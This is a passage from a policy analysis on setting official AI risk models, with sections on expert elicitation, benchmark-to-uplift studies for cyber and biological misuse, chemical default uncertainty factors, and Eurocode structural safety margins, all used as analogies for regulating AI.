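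The SSHAC process comes from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies of the seismic hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different average estimates for the same sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) looked into why, and concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were more procedural than technical. Its process separates roles that other panels mix. Resource experts present data, proponents argue for particular models, and evaluators have to weigh all the models, including ones they have argued against elsewhere.

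In the more demanding versions, the evaluators hold three workshops, on the data, the competing models and the preliminary results. They then build a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible model with a weight and written reasons. A review panel follows the work from the start and can object while changes are still possible. The evaluators aim to represent the full range of interpretations that informed specialists could defend, rather than count the attendees' votes. Such a study can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is a problem if AI estimates go out of date within months.

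### When the weights decide the outcome

Equal weights and performance weights can put the same AI model on different sides of a trigger. In the invented case from the previous section, the trigger is $100 million of added yearly damage, 100 criminal groups make six attempts each, and each success causes $2.5 million of harm. Three experts put the chance of success at 6, 9 and 18 per cent.

All three experts also answered 20 seed questions, giving equally narrow 90 per cent ranges. The true answer fell outside the first expert's range twice, as expected for 90 per cent ranges, the second's four times and the third's six times. If the hits and misses are spread evenly on either side of the median, the calibration scores are 1, 0.62 and 0.10, which give weights of 58, 36 and 6 per cent.

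| Way of combining the estimates | Official success chance | Added yearly damage | Passes the $100m trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11% | $125m | Yes |
| Median | 9% | $95m | No |
| Performance weights | 7.8% | $77m | No |
| Performance weights, if the third expert had missed four questions | 10.2% | $112m | Yes |

In the last row, two seed questions about other matters change what the developer has to do. Cooke's method needs enough seed questions to make such chance effects unlikely, and they have to resemble the questions the agency wants answered. An agency could find plenty of seed questions about past cyberattacks, but far fewer about what AI adds to an attack, because few trials have measured it.

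### Asking experts what a Cybench score means

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried out the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The workshop covered one step of an attack on a large American company, the step where criminals who have got in through a phishing email create and deploy malware. Forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. The experts looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, which the fastest human teams had solved in anywhere from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the criminals' chance of success if that were the hardest one their AI model could solve.

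Eleven of the twenty people invited accepted, and seven finished. The analysts dropped two who had misread the question, which left five. On average, these five thought the AI models of late 2024 raised the chance of success to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

That upper range is wide because the experts worked in two groups, which reached different positions through discussion. For the hardest task, the five final estimates were 70, 70, 75, 38 and 38 per cent. The mean is 58 per cent, which is not close to any expert's estimate, and the median is 70. A sixth estimate of 38 would have lowered the median to 54. One group thought that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so an AI model that solved hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that puzzles are well-defined and isolated, whereas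 real malware development involves many interconnected problems at once.

Averaging the two positions hides the disagreement between them. A SSHAC-style panel would represent them as two branches of a logic tree and explain the weight it gave each one. If a later trial showed that puzzle scores carry over to real attacks, the agency could change the weights without starting again. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't resolve the disagreement, and recommend measuring how much AI helps people in realistic work.

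The workshop also showed how much estimates depend on the wording of a question. Participants wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task once or every time. Some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty made them feel they should raise their estimate with each one. An agency could put those details in the question and shuffle the tasks.

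### SaferAI's larger study and its checks

For its study of nine cyberattack pathways, SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one pathway, ransomware against small firms, but each gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, over two rounds. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were probably much too confident, or not confident enough.

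SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad baseline figures. The team changed three of the twelve probabilities in one risk model, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The team had raised the attacker's chance of running code on the victim's machines from 50 to 85 per cent, and the expert suggested 60. It had cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90 to 25 per cent, and the expert replied that this step would not be much of an obstacle. It had raised the third probability from 70 to 90 per cent, and the expert said only that this felt a little high.

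Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that their review process works, at least for cyberattacks, but the evidence is thin. They tested only one reviewer, warned that reviewer that some values might be false, and made large changes to the values. A regulator could run a better test with several reviewers and subtler errors, and also count how often the reviewers objected to genuine figures. The test also covered only baselines, and errors in uplift may be harder to spot because reviewers have less experience to compare them with.

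### Language models as estimators

SaferAI based most of its uplift figures on estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts with different backgrounds. SaferAI used simulated experts because it needed thousands of estimates, more than its human experts could provide. It instructed the model to analyse the benchmark task, set plausible bounds, criticise its first answer and then give a final estimate with reasons.

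On the ransomware pathway, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 per cent. Murray and colleagues say this matches their earlier experiments, in which language models tended to agree with the more conservative human experts. An agency that relied on simulated experts might therefore settle the dispute over what puzzle scores mean in the conservative experts' favour without anyone deciding to do so.

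Five characters played by one AI model also don't provide independent opinions, so their close agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is certain. If the model comes from a company subject to the rules, that company's product is helping to set them. A public body could still use language models to draft estimates, look for inconsistencies and find the figures that most need human attention.

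*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best language models scored better than the human crowd on forecasting tournament questions, but significantly worse than expert forecasters. Newer models may have closed that gap. Unlike tournament questions, however, most questions about uplift are never resolved, so forecasts about them can't be scored.

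### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve expert predictions, ran a much larger elicitation on biological risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again under various assumptions about what AI could do.

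The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25 per cent. That fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This suggests that safeguards outside AI companies' control could greatly affect an official model's result.

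Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. An agency that had planned around the experts' timing would have been at least five years late.

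The early arrival also makes the 1.5 per cent figure hard to use. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s may imagine an AI model that is far ahead of o3 in other ways too, and estimate the risk from all of its abilities. This might explain why the median was higher for passing a test than for half of non-experts being able to make a virus, even though the second is much closer to an actual attack. The difference could also be noise. Applying the 1.5 per cent directly to o3 would be a mistake, and the agency would need to ask the experts again once they could see what else the model could do.

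### What a laboratory trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) measured uplift directly. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The others also had the leading AI models of summer 2025, including o3, without their safety classifiers. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

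So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73 per cent for a tripling. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored.

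The trial therefore makes it unlikely that the AI models of mid-2025 had a very large effect on novices' performance in tasks like these, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. It is much weaker evidence about later models. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Better models, better tools or more practised users could change the result. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the trial did not test people who already had laboratory skills.

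The most useful finding for an official risk model may be that novices with access to o3 mostly failed in the laboratory, even though o3 matched top virologists on a written test. An uplift estimate based on the test score alone could easily have been much higher than the uplift seen in the laboratory.

The experts did predict more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The last column divides each group's median for AI users by its median for internet users, so it is only a rough guide to the uplift that group expected.

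| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest on the success rates and the virologists did worst, but the order is reversed for the ratio. An agency that used this trial as a seed question should score whichever of the two its conversion uses. The groups were small, and the trial's interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. The result contradicts the predicted success rates for AI users much more clearly than the predicted uplift.

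The forecasters who predicted the trial best also disagreed widely about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. In the first survey, the middle half of all forecasters put that risk between 0.005 and 1 per cent, a 200-fold range, with a median of 0.3 per cent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the middle half ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, with a median of 0.18 per cent. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

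Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different trial result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success rates to roughly double the risk. An official model needs this kind of link between trial results and risk because a trial measures only one part of a pathway.

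### Putting a figure on harm

One problem specific to harm parameters is heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Suppose 99 attacks out of 100 cost $1 million each and the last costs $1 billion. The median is $1 million, but the average is about $11 million. An expert asked for a best guess and a 90 per cent range could truthfully leave the billion-dollar case out of both. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk in such cases and advise modelling extreme events separately. One way is to ask experts how likely the damage is to exceed $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion.

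*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups and puts the death toll of a resulting epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. It estimates that if AI helped more people to make viruses and plan attacks, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected yearly deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a similar starting point but a smaller rise, to 8,000 deaths a year.

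The 14,000 figure is the median of a simulation whose 90 per cent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. An official model based on expected harm would need the mean. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for the product of several uncertain factors, the mean is about four times the median. Using the mean would then raise the estimated increase due to AI from 12,000 to about 50,000 deaths a year, without any change in the experts' estimates.

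Comparing deaths with money adds a value judgement. Righetti equates the 12,000 additional deaths with about $100 billion, or a little over $8 million per death, and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. At $3 million per death, close to the value that British transport officials use, the total would be $36 billion, well short of that definition. The two limits in Anthropic's leaked draft bill imply a value of about $20 million for each death or serious injury.

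SaferAI's cyber models avoid the problem by counting only economic damage in dollars, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. If an agency did the same, its total for an attack that shut down a hospital would include the hospital's repair bill and lost income but not the harm to patients.

The exchange rate between different kinds of harm is a political choice, like the acceptable level of risk. Whether one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than 10,000 separate deaths is also a political choice. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites treat the single disaster as worse, and reduce the tolerated frequency a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. An agency would therefore do better to ask its experts for separate figures for deaths, injuries, days without power and repair costs.

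### What makes a panel official

The studies above were research, so their organisers could invite anyone willing. A panel whose figures can stop a product needs stricter rules, starting with who sits on it. One more sceptic would have moved the Cybench median by 16 points, so an agency should publish its selection criteria before it names anyone and include experts from each side of any known dispute. It should also pay panellists properly, because only about a fifth of the experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part, and those with weeks to spare may not be typical of their field.

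Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because developers' staff know the most about their AI models. The SSHAC roles could address this by letting company staff present data or argue for a model without being among the evaluators who set the weights. Independent researchers also have overlapping roles. Luca Righetti is an author of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study and the bioterrorism model. Pierre-François Gimenez took part in the Cybench workshop and is an author of the paper about it. Such overlap is normal in a small field and no reason to distrust the work, but an agency should disclose it and avoid treating these studies as fully independent confirmation of each other.

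The panel should publish its reasons along with its numbers. Outsiders can see the split among experts at the Cybench workshop only because Murray and colleagues printed every anonymised estimate, along with the explanations experts gave. Publishing reasons may be unsafe for biological weapons. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament did not collect written reasons for forecasts of catastrophic risks from pathogens, because they feared the discussion might produce dangerous information. An official panel on such risks might have to restrict its full reasons to reviewers with security clearance.

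The record should show how disagreement among the experts affects the result. The agency could do this by running the whole calculation separately with each expert's figures. In the invented example, the three experts' estimates give added damage of $50 million, $95 million and $230 million. Only the last would put the developer over the $100 million limit, but the equal-weight average does too. A developer ordered to pause would want to know that, as would a court reviewing the order.

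## Default values and when to depart from them: chemical risk assessment

Experts disagree about uplift and take weeks to consult, so an agency would need default values to use until better evidence arrives. Chemical regulators have used default values since the 1950s. They have to decide how much of a substance people can safely swallow every day. Because they cannot ethically give volunteers harmful doses, they mostly rely on animal studies and use a set of fixed numbers to convert the results into a limit for humans.

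### The reference dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls its limit a reference dose. It is an estimate of the amount a person could take in every day for a lifetime without an appreciable risk of harm. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) gives the formula:

*reference dose = highest dose without observed harm ÷ (uncertainty factors × modifying factor)*

The starting dose comes from an experiment, usually on rats or mice. Each uncertainty factor is normally 10. EPA divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. It divides by 10 again if the study was too short to show the effects of long-term exposure, and again if even the lowest dose tested did harm. The modifying factor reflects a scientist's judgement of anything else, such as gaps in the data, and is usually 1.

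Suppose rats in a long study show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.5, or 35 milligrams a day for an adult weighing 70 kilograms. If nobody has tested whether the substance affects pregnancy, a further factor of 10 for missing data could lower the reference dose to 0.05, even though the substance is no more toxic than before. EPA mentions the arguments that such a penalty is prudent and that it gives others a reason to produce the missing data.

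EPA treats the reference dose as uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten. Officials then weigh costs, benefits and the wording of the relevant law, so the same reference dose can lead to different legal limits for a pesticide in food and a contaminant in water. An AI rule triggered automatically by a risk estimate would give that estimate more weight than EPA gives the reference dose.

The starting dose also tends to be higher when the study is weak, because a study with few animals can easily miss a harmful effect. This flaw matters for any rule based on tests. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, note that some doses without observed harm may have effects as large as 25 per cent. Many regulators therefore prefer a benchmark dose. They choose a small response, such as a 10 per cent rise in liver damage,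 fit a curve to the results, and take the lower confidence limit of the dose that would cause that response. A small study gives a wide confidence interval and so a lower starting dose, which removes the reward for weak testing.

### Where the tens came from

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing by a safety factor of 100 in 1954, and an international committee on food additives adopted the figure a few years later. According to Martin and colleagues, the number was arbitrary and was originally meant to cover several things, including the chance that additives make one another more harmful. By the early 1980s regulators no longer used it to cover interactions between additives, and treated the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between species multiplied by a factor of 10 for differences among people.

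In the early 1990s the toxicologist A. G. Renwick split each factor of 10 into two parts, one for differences in how the body absorbs, breaks down and removes a substance, and one for differences in how strongly the tissues respond. For differences between species, his limited data would have supported a factor of 10 for the first part alone. He chose smaller values that kept the overall factor at 100, partly so that regulators would not have to reassess every chemical.

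Later data partly support the factors of 10. In a comparison of 63 cancer drugs, the toxic dose for rats was typically 2.6 times the highest dose that patients tolerated, but for one drug in twenty it was at least 21.7 times. For mice, the typical ratio was 8, and for one drug in twenty it was at least 50.9. A factor of 10 therefore covers the typical drug but not a fair number of others, although cancer drugs are a poor sample of all chemicals. For differences among people, one analysis estimated that a factor of 10 fails to cover 162 healthy adults per million. Martin and colleagues consider between one and ten per million acceptable, but no law sets that level, so nobody can say whether the factor is large enough. Structural engineers, by contrast, can derive safety factors from a stated reliability target.

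### How caution compounds

Critics have long argued that multiplying several cautious numbers gives an absurdly cautious result. Their arithmetic is sound if each number really is cautious. If each tenfold factor is large enough for 95 per cent of chemicals, and the true ratios are independent and lognormal with a median of 1, then two factors multiplied together cover 99 per cent of chemicals. A combined factor of 26, instead of 100, would be enough to cover 95 per cent. Four factors multiply to 10,000, but 100 would be enough for the same 95 per cent coverage.

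The real factors do not fit those assumptions. Small animals usually tolerate more of a substance per kilogram of body weight than people do, by a factor of about 4 for rats and 7 for mice. Most of the first factor of ten is therefore a best estimate of this difference, which leaves a factor of only 2.5 for caution with rats and about 1.4 with mice. Martin and colleagues reviewed several estimates of how often the standard 100 is too small, which ranged from under 5 per cent of chemicals to nearly 40 per cent. The analysis they trust most implies 15 to 20 per cent for rat studies, without counting especially sensitive groups. The standard 100 is therefore probably less cautious than its critics suppose, though multiplying more factors together may still be excessive.

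This makes reference doses hard to compare. Chiu (2020) points out that the amount of caution is unknown and grows with the number of factors, so one assessment may be much more cautious than another. A manufacturer choosing between two solvents could pick the more dangerous one because scientists have studied it better.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Science and Decisions* (2009), EPA set no reference dose for a chemical if the combined uncertainty factor would exceed 3,000. Several of its programmes then treated a chemical without a reference dose as if it posed no risk worth regulating. A company with some gaps in its data therefore faced a stricter limit, but might have faced none if the gaps were very large.

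### Replacing a default with a measurement

Splitting the tens let assessors replace one part of the 100 at a time. The usual values are 4 and 2.5 for differences between species, and 3.16 and 3.16 for differences among people. A data-derived extrapolation factor is a measured value that replaces one of these. In the example above, suppose laboratory work shows that people clear the substance half as fast as rats, so 2 replaces the default 4. The combined factor falls from 100 to 50, and the reference dose rises from 0.5 to 1. If people instead clear it one-eighth as fast, the combined factor becomes 200 and the reference dose falls to 0.25.

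For boron, EPA lowered the combined factor from the default of 100 to 66, using data on how quickly the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women remove the element. All three outside reviewers supported using the data. A scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worried that EPA might in future drop a protective factor on "a scrap of evidence".

A biological argument is sometimes enough to justify departing from a default. In *Re‐evaluation of sucralose (E 955) as a food additive* (2026), a panel of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) judged that the sweetener's one relevant effect, lower body weight in animals, probably came from its direct action on the gut. Differences in how the body absorbs and removes sucralose therefore did not matter, so the panel could set both factors for those differences to 1. It found no data to justify changing the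 default of 3.2 for differences in how people's tissues respond.

Regulators also disagree about the defaults themselves. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the official guidance adjusts for the size of the test animal, then applies factors of 2.5 for other species differences and 10 for differences among people. To extrapolate from a 90-day study to long-term exposure, it uses a factor of 2, while EPA's 1993 guidelines use 10. The table applies both sets of defaults to a starting dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram per day.

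| Study | EPA's standard tens | Resulting limit | REACH factors | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, rats | 100 | 0.5 | 4 × 2.5 × 10 = 100 | 0.5 |
| Long-term, mice | 100 | 0.5 | 7 × 2.5 × 10 = 175 | 0.29 |
| Long-term, dogs | 100 | 0.5 | 1.4 × 2.5 × 10 = 35 | 1.4 |
| 90-day, rats | 1,000 | 0.05 | 4 × 2.5 × 10 × 2 = 200 | 0.25 |

The last row shows a fivefold difference between two competent regulators with the same data. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, reviewed the evidence on study length for EFSA and endorsed the factor of 2. In 289 pesticide evaluations, safe doses for rats were typically 2.5 times higher in the shorter studies, and over 5 times higher in a quarter of the comparisons. Both figures exceed 2, but much of the gap seems to come from the design of the studies. For instance, older rats eat less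 for their weight, so the same feed gives them a smaller dose.

### Who has to prove what

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) framed the policy debate. Its committee recognised that science alone could not choose between the available assumptions, so agencies needed a policy for choosing them. It recommended writing these choices into uniform guidelines, to keep assessments consistent and stop people from manipulating the results. A default was to be the best choice "in the absence of data to the contrary", which left open how much contrary data an agency should require before departing from the default.

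A National Academies committee returned to the subject in 1994 but could not agree on the principles. Some members wanted plausible defaults that favoured protecting health. Others wanted the most scientifically plausible assumption, whether or not it favoured health. The committee concluded that this was a choice between values.

By 2005 EPA had switched to examining all the relevant data first and using a default only if the data proved unusable. The 2009 National Academy of Sciences committee supported examining the science more fully but feared that this policy would reopen every assumption in every assessment. Staff might have to work through thousands of references, and each decision would be easier to challenge and delay. One member objected to contrasting data with defaults at all, because most defaults summarise decades of data on many substances.

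The 2009 committee recommended that EPA drop a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", and publish specific criteria for each default in advance. EPA already had some such criteria, including for chemicals that cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that builds up in their kidneys. A company that wants EPA to disregard these tumours must show that the protein accumulates, that the kidney damage follows a known sequence, and that this process causes most of the tumours. Showing the last point also requires evidence from mice and female rats. A company can read these criteria and know which experiments to pay for.

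The committee set a lower standard for reporting an alternative assumption than for replacing the default. If an alternative is about as plausible as the default, EPA should publish the results under both but still base its decision on the default. The committee also wanted EPA to replace its unstated assumptions with explicit ones, starting with how it treats untested chemicals.

The rules for departing from a default can matter more than the default itself. In 1996 Congress required an extra safety factor of 10 to protect children from pesticides unless EPA had reliable evidence for another value. A review of 59 cases found that EPA had judged the full factor unnecessary in 48. The count alone doesn't show whether companies had produced the data, as the law intended, or EPA was too easily satisfied.

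Supporters of defaults have a good practical case. Defaults let an agency act before the science is complete and treat companies alike, and they give companies a reason to do research. But this incentive depends on the default being cautious, because a company has no reason to pay for measurements that it expects to make its product look worse. Martin and colleagues doubt that today's factors are cautious enough to encourage much research. They also complain that claims about how conservative the factors are conceal value judgements. That is true, but any replacement would contain value judgements too, and critics can at least challenge a default that is published.

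The charge that defaults stay in use after their evidence is out of date is harder to answer. Bennekou and colleagues kept the factor of 100 in October 2026, 72 years after Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed it. They think an international group should re-examine its scientific basis, but so many countries use the factor that EFSA cannot sensibly change it alone.

### Departures from an AI conversion

An official conversion from test scores to uplift would be the same kind of default. In the invented example from earlier sections, cutting the official success chance from 12 to 8 per cent brought the developer under the trigger, so a developer in that position has a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure.

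The boron data applied only to boron, so using them did not change the limit for any other chemical. But evidence that criminals gain less than expected from an AI model scoring 70 per cent is mostly about criminals and the test, so it applies to every model with that score. If the agency accepted this evidence only for the developer that paid for the study, two models with the same score would be assigned different uplifts, and the results would no longer be comparable. The agency should instead change the conversion from score to uplift for every developer. It should make an exception for a single developer only if the evidence shows that its model differs from others with the same score.

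Anyone should be able to propose a change, including independent researchers and likely victims such as hospitals. Developers have the money for studies, but they mainly want evidence that lowers the estimate. The agency could adopt the "clearly superior" standard and publish criteria for each conversion. For the chance of a successful attack, the criteria might require participants with the same skills as the attackers in the pathway, a current AI model without its safeguards, and enough participants to detect the disputed effect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to meet the last condition, so it would not justify setting uplift to zero.

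Developers should also have to register their studies before starting and submit all the results. Suppose the official conversion is correct and ten developers each run a small trial. Some will get low estimates by chance, and if only those reach the agency, the conversion will gradually become too low.

Departures from a default should be able to raise the estimated risk as well as lower it, as they can for chemicals. Developers would have no reason to fund research if departures could only raise the estimate. But allowing only reductions would keep an overly lenient default in place, however much evidence accumulated against it. An agency might reasonably accept weaker evidence for an increase than for a reduction, since missing a real danger could be the worse mistake, but it should say openly that it is doing so.

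The agency also needs a default score for missing tests. In the invented example, a score of about 55 per cent meets the trigger. If the agency assumed a score of 50 for any untested model, a developer expecting 70 would skip the test to stay below the trigger. The assumed score must be high enough that any developer with a safe model is better off testing. It should also apply however much data is missing, to avoid the gap that EPA left for poorly studied chemicals. Where a developer could easily run the test, the agency may do better to order it, just as EFSA prefers to obtain missing data before adding another factor.

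### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

A dose in milligrams per kilogram means the same thing in every laboratory, as it did in 1954. But a score of 70 per cent on an AI test depends on the tools the model had, how many attempts it made, and whether its training data included the answers. Even if a score means the same thing for two of today's models, it may not for next year's. Toxicologists have also been able to check their default factors of ten against hundreds of substances, while researchers have run only a few trials of how much AI helps attackers.

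The more serious difference is that attackers adapt, whereas a chemical does not become more toxic because a regulator has set a limit for it. Criminals can switch to the kind of attack an AI model is best at, combine two models that each fall below the trigger, or look for victims with the weakest defences. A conversion based on how they behaved last year can therefore be wrong this year, even if every measurement behind it was accurate. The factor of 100 could last for decades partly because the biology of rats and people barely changes. Official chemical assessments are often slow, and an AI conversion that took as long to revise would probably be out of date before it took effect.

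## Choosing safety margins to meet a stated target: structural design codes

Building codes set their safety margins to meet a stated target, unlike the factor of 100 used for chemicals. Any engineer can check a design against that target with arithmetic, without calculating a probability. An agency could write an official risk model in the same way, with a margin for each uncertain figure and a simple comparison at the end.

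### A beam under the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes are the European standards for designing buildings and other structures. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002) is the British edition of EN 1990, the first Eurocode, which contains the basic rules. An engineer starts from characteristic values, deliberately unfavourable figures for each load and strength. The characteristic snow or wind load normally has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in a given year. The characteristic strength of a material is normally the value that 95 per cent of samples would exceed.

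The engineer then multiplies each load by a partial factor and divides each strength by another. The usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the structure's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people, furniture, snow and wind. The design passes if the effect of the factored loads does not exceed the factored resistance.

Suppose a steel beam spans six metres between two supports. It carries a permanent load of 10 kilonewtons per metre and a variable load of 12. The factored load is (1.35 × 10) + (1.5 × 12), or 31.5. The largest bending moment is the load times the span squared, divided by eight, which gives 142 kilonewton-metres. If the beam's characteristic resistance is 160 and the factor for steel is 1.0, the beam passes. If the owner stores heavier goods and the variable load rises to 15, the moment rises to 162 and the beam fails.

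Steel has a safety factor of 1.0, but much of its margin is already in its characteristic strength. According to *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023), this value is so far below the average that only about one steel sample in 10,000 is weaker. For concrete and timber, which have factors of 1.5 and 1.3, one in 20 is weaker. An AI agency would similarly have to publish how cautious its conversions already are, or nobody could judge the safety factors it adds to them.

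### From a target to a factor

The probability behind these rules comes from a limit-state function:

*g = R − E*

The safety margin of a structure is *g = R − E*, where *R* is the resistance and *E* is the effect of the loads. The structure survives if *g* is above zero. Because *R* and *E* are uncertain, *g* is too, and the reliability index, *β*, is the mean of *g* divided by its standard deviation. If *g* follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure is *Φ(−β)*, where *Φ* is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The target index in EN 1990 for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

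Another beam's resistance has a mean of 185 and a standard deviation of 20. The largest load effect in 50 years has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 15. The mean of *g* is 95, its standard deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25, and the index is 95/25 = 3.8.

If this beam fails, the most likely combination is an unusually high load effect and an unusually low resistance, both about 124. That is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean load effect and 3.0 below the mean resistance. An engineer can therefore check for an index of 3.8, without calculating it, by comparing design values of load effect and resistance set at those two distances. A partial factor accounts for the difference between the characteristic value and the more extreme design value. For a wide range of structures, EN 1990 sets the distances for load effect and resistance at 0.7 and 0.8 times the target index, respectively,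 so code writers can choose load factors without knowing which material each load will act on.

One set of factors has to work for many structures, and few of them will hit the target exactly. Calibration means designing a set of representative structures with trial factors, calculating each index, and adjusting the factors to minimise

*Σ w (β − β target)²*

where *w* is the weight given to each kind of structure. Köhler and colleagues did this for 810 design cases, with more weight on the common ones. Under the simplest of the code's rules for combining loads, today's factors gave an average index of 3.74, close to the target. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from about a 1 in 120 chance of failure to 1 in 300,000. Separate factors for different variable loads (1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for loads such as people and furniture), with 1.19 for permanent loads, cut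 the standard deviation of the index from 0.46 to 0.24.

Most of the existing factors are based mainly on long building experience (EN 1990), not on such a calculation. Steel designers around 1950 used a single factor of about 1.7, and Taras (2021) counts around 70 years of experience with essentially the same notional level of safety for standard steels. Engineers could therefore set a target that matched buildings people already accepted. An AI agency has no comparable record, so its target would have to come from the political choice about acceptable risk.

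National choices also make results under a common code less comparable. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated reliability indices for 20 European countries, using the parameters each had chosen. The results ranged from 2.9 for a Latvian composite floor slab to 6.8 for a British masonry wall. National choices explain only part of this gap, because the slab and the wall are different parts of a building. Still, if countries shared an official AI model but set their own parameters, their results could become less comparable in a similar way.

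### Why 7 in 100,000 is not a failure rate

EN 1990 describes its failure probability as notional. The calculation leaves out human error, which strongly affects how often structures actually fail. Codes deal with errors through supervision and inspection, and with unforeseen damage through separate rules on robustness. The reliability index also usually applies to one part of a structure, and a building may stay standing when a single beam passes its limit.

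*Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) compares calculations from 21 publications with records of real collapses. Excluding earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability of collapse was about 1 in 94,000 a year, and the observed frequency was about 1 in 300,000. On average, the calculations therefore erred somewhat on the safe side, although the publications did not cover a representative sample of buildings. Individual results, including those for earthquakes, ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 billion billion, so the comparison gives little reason to trust any single figure.

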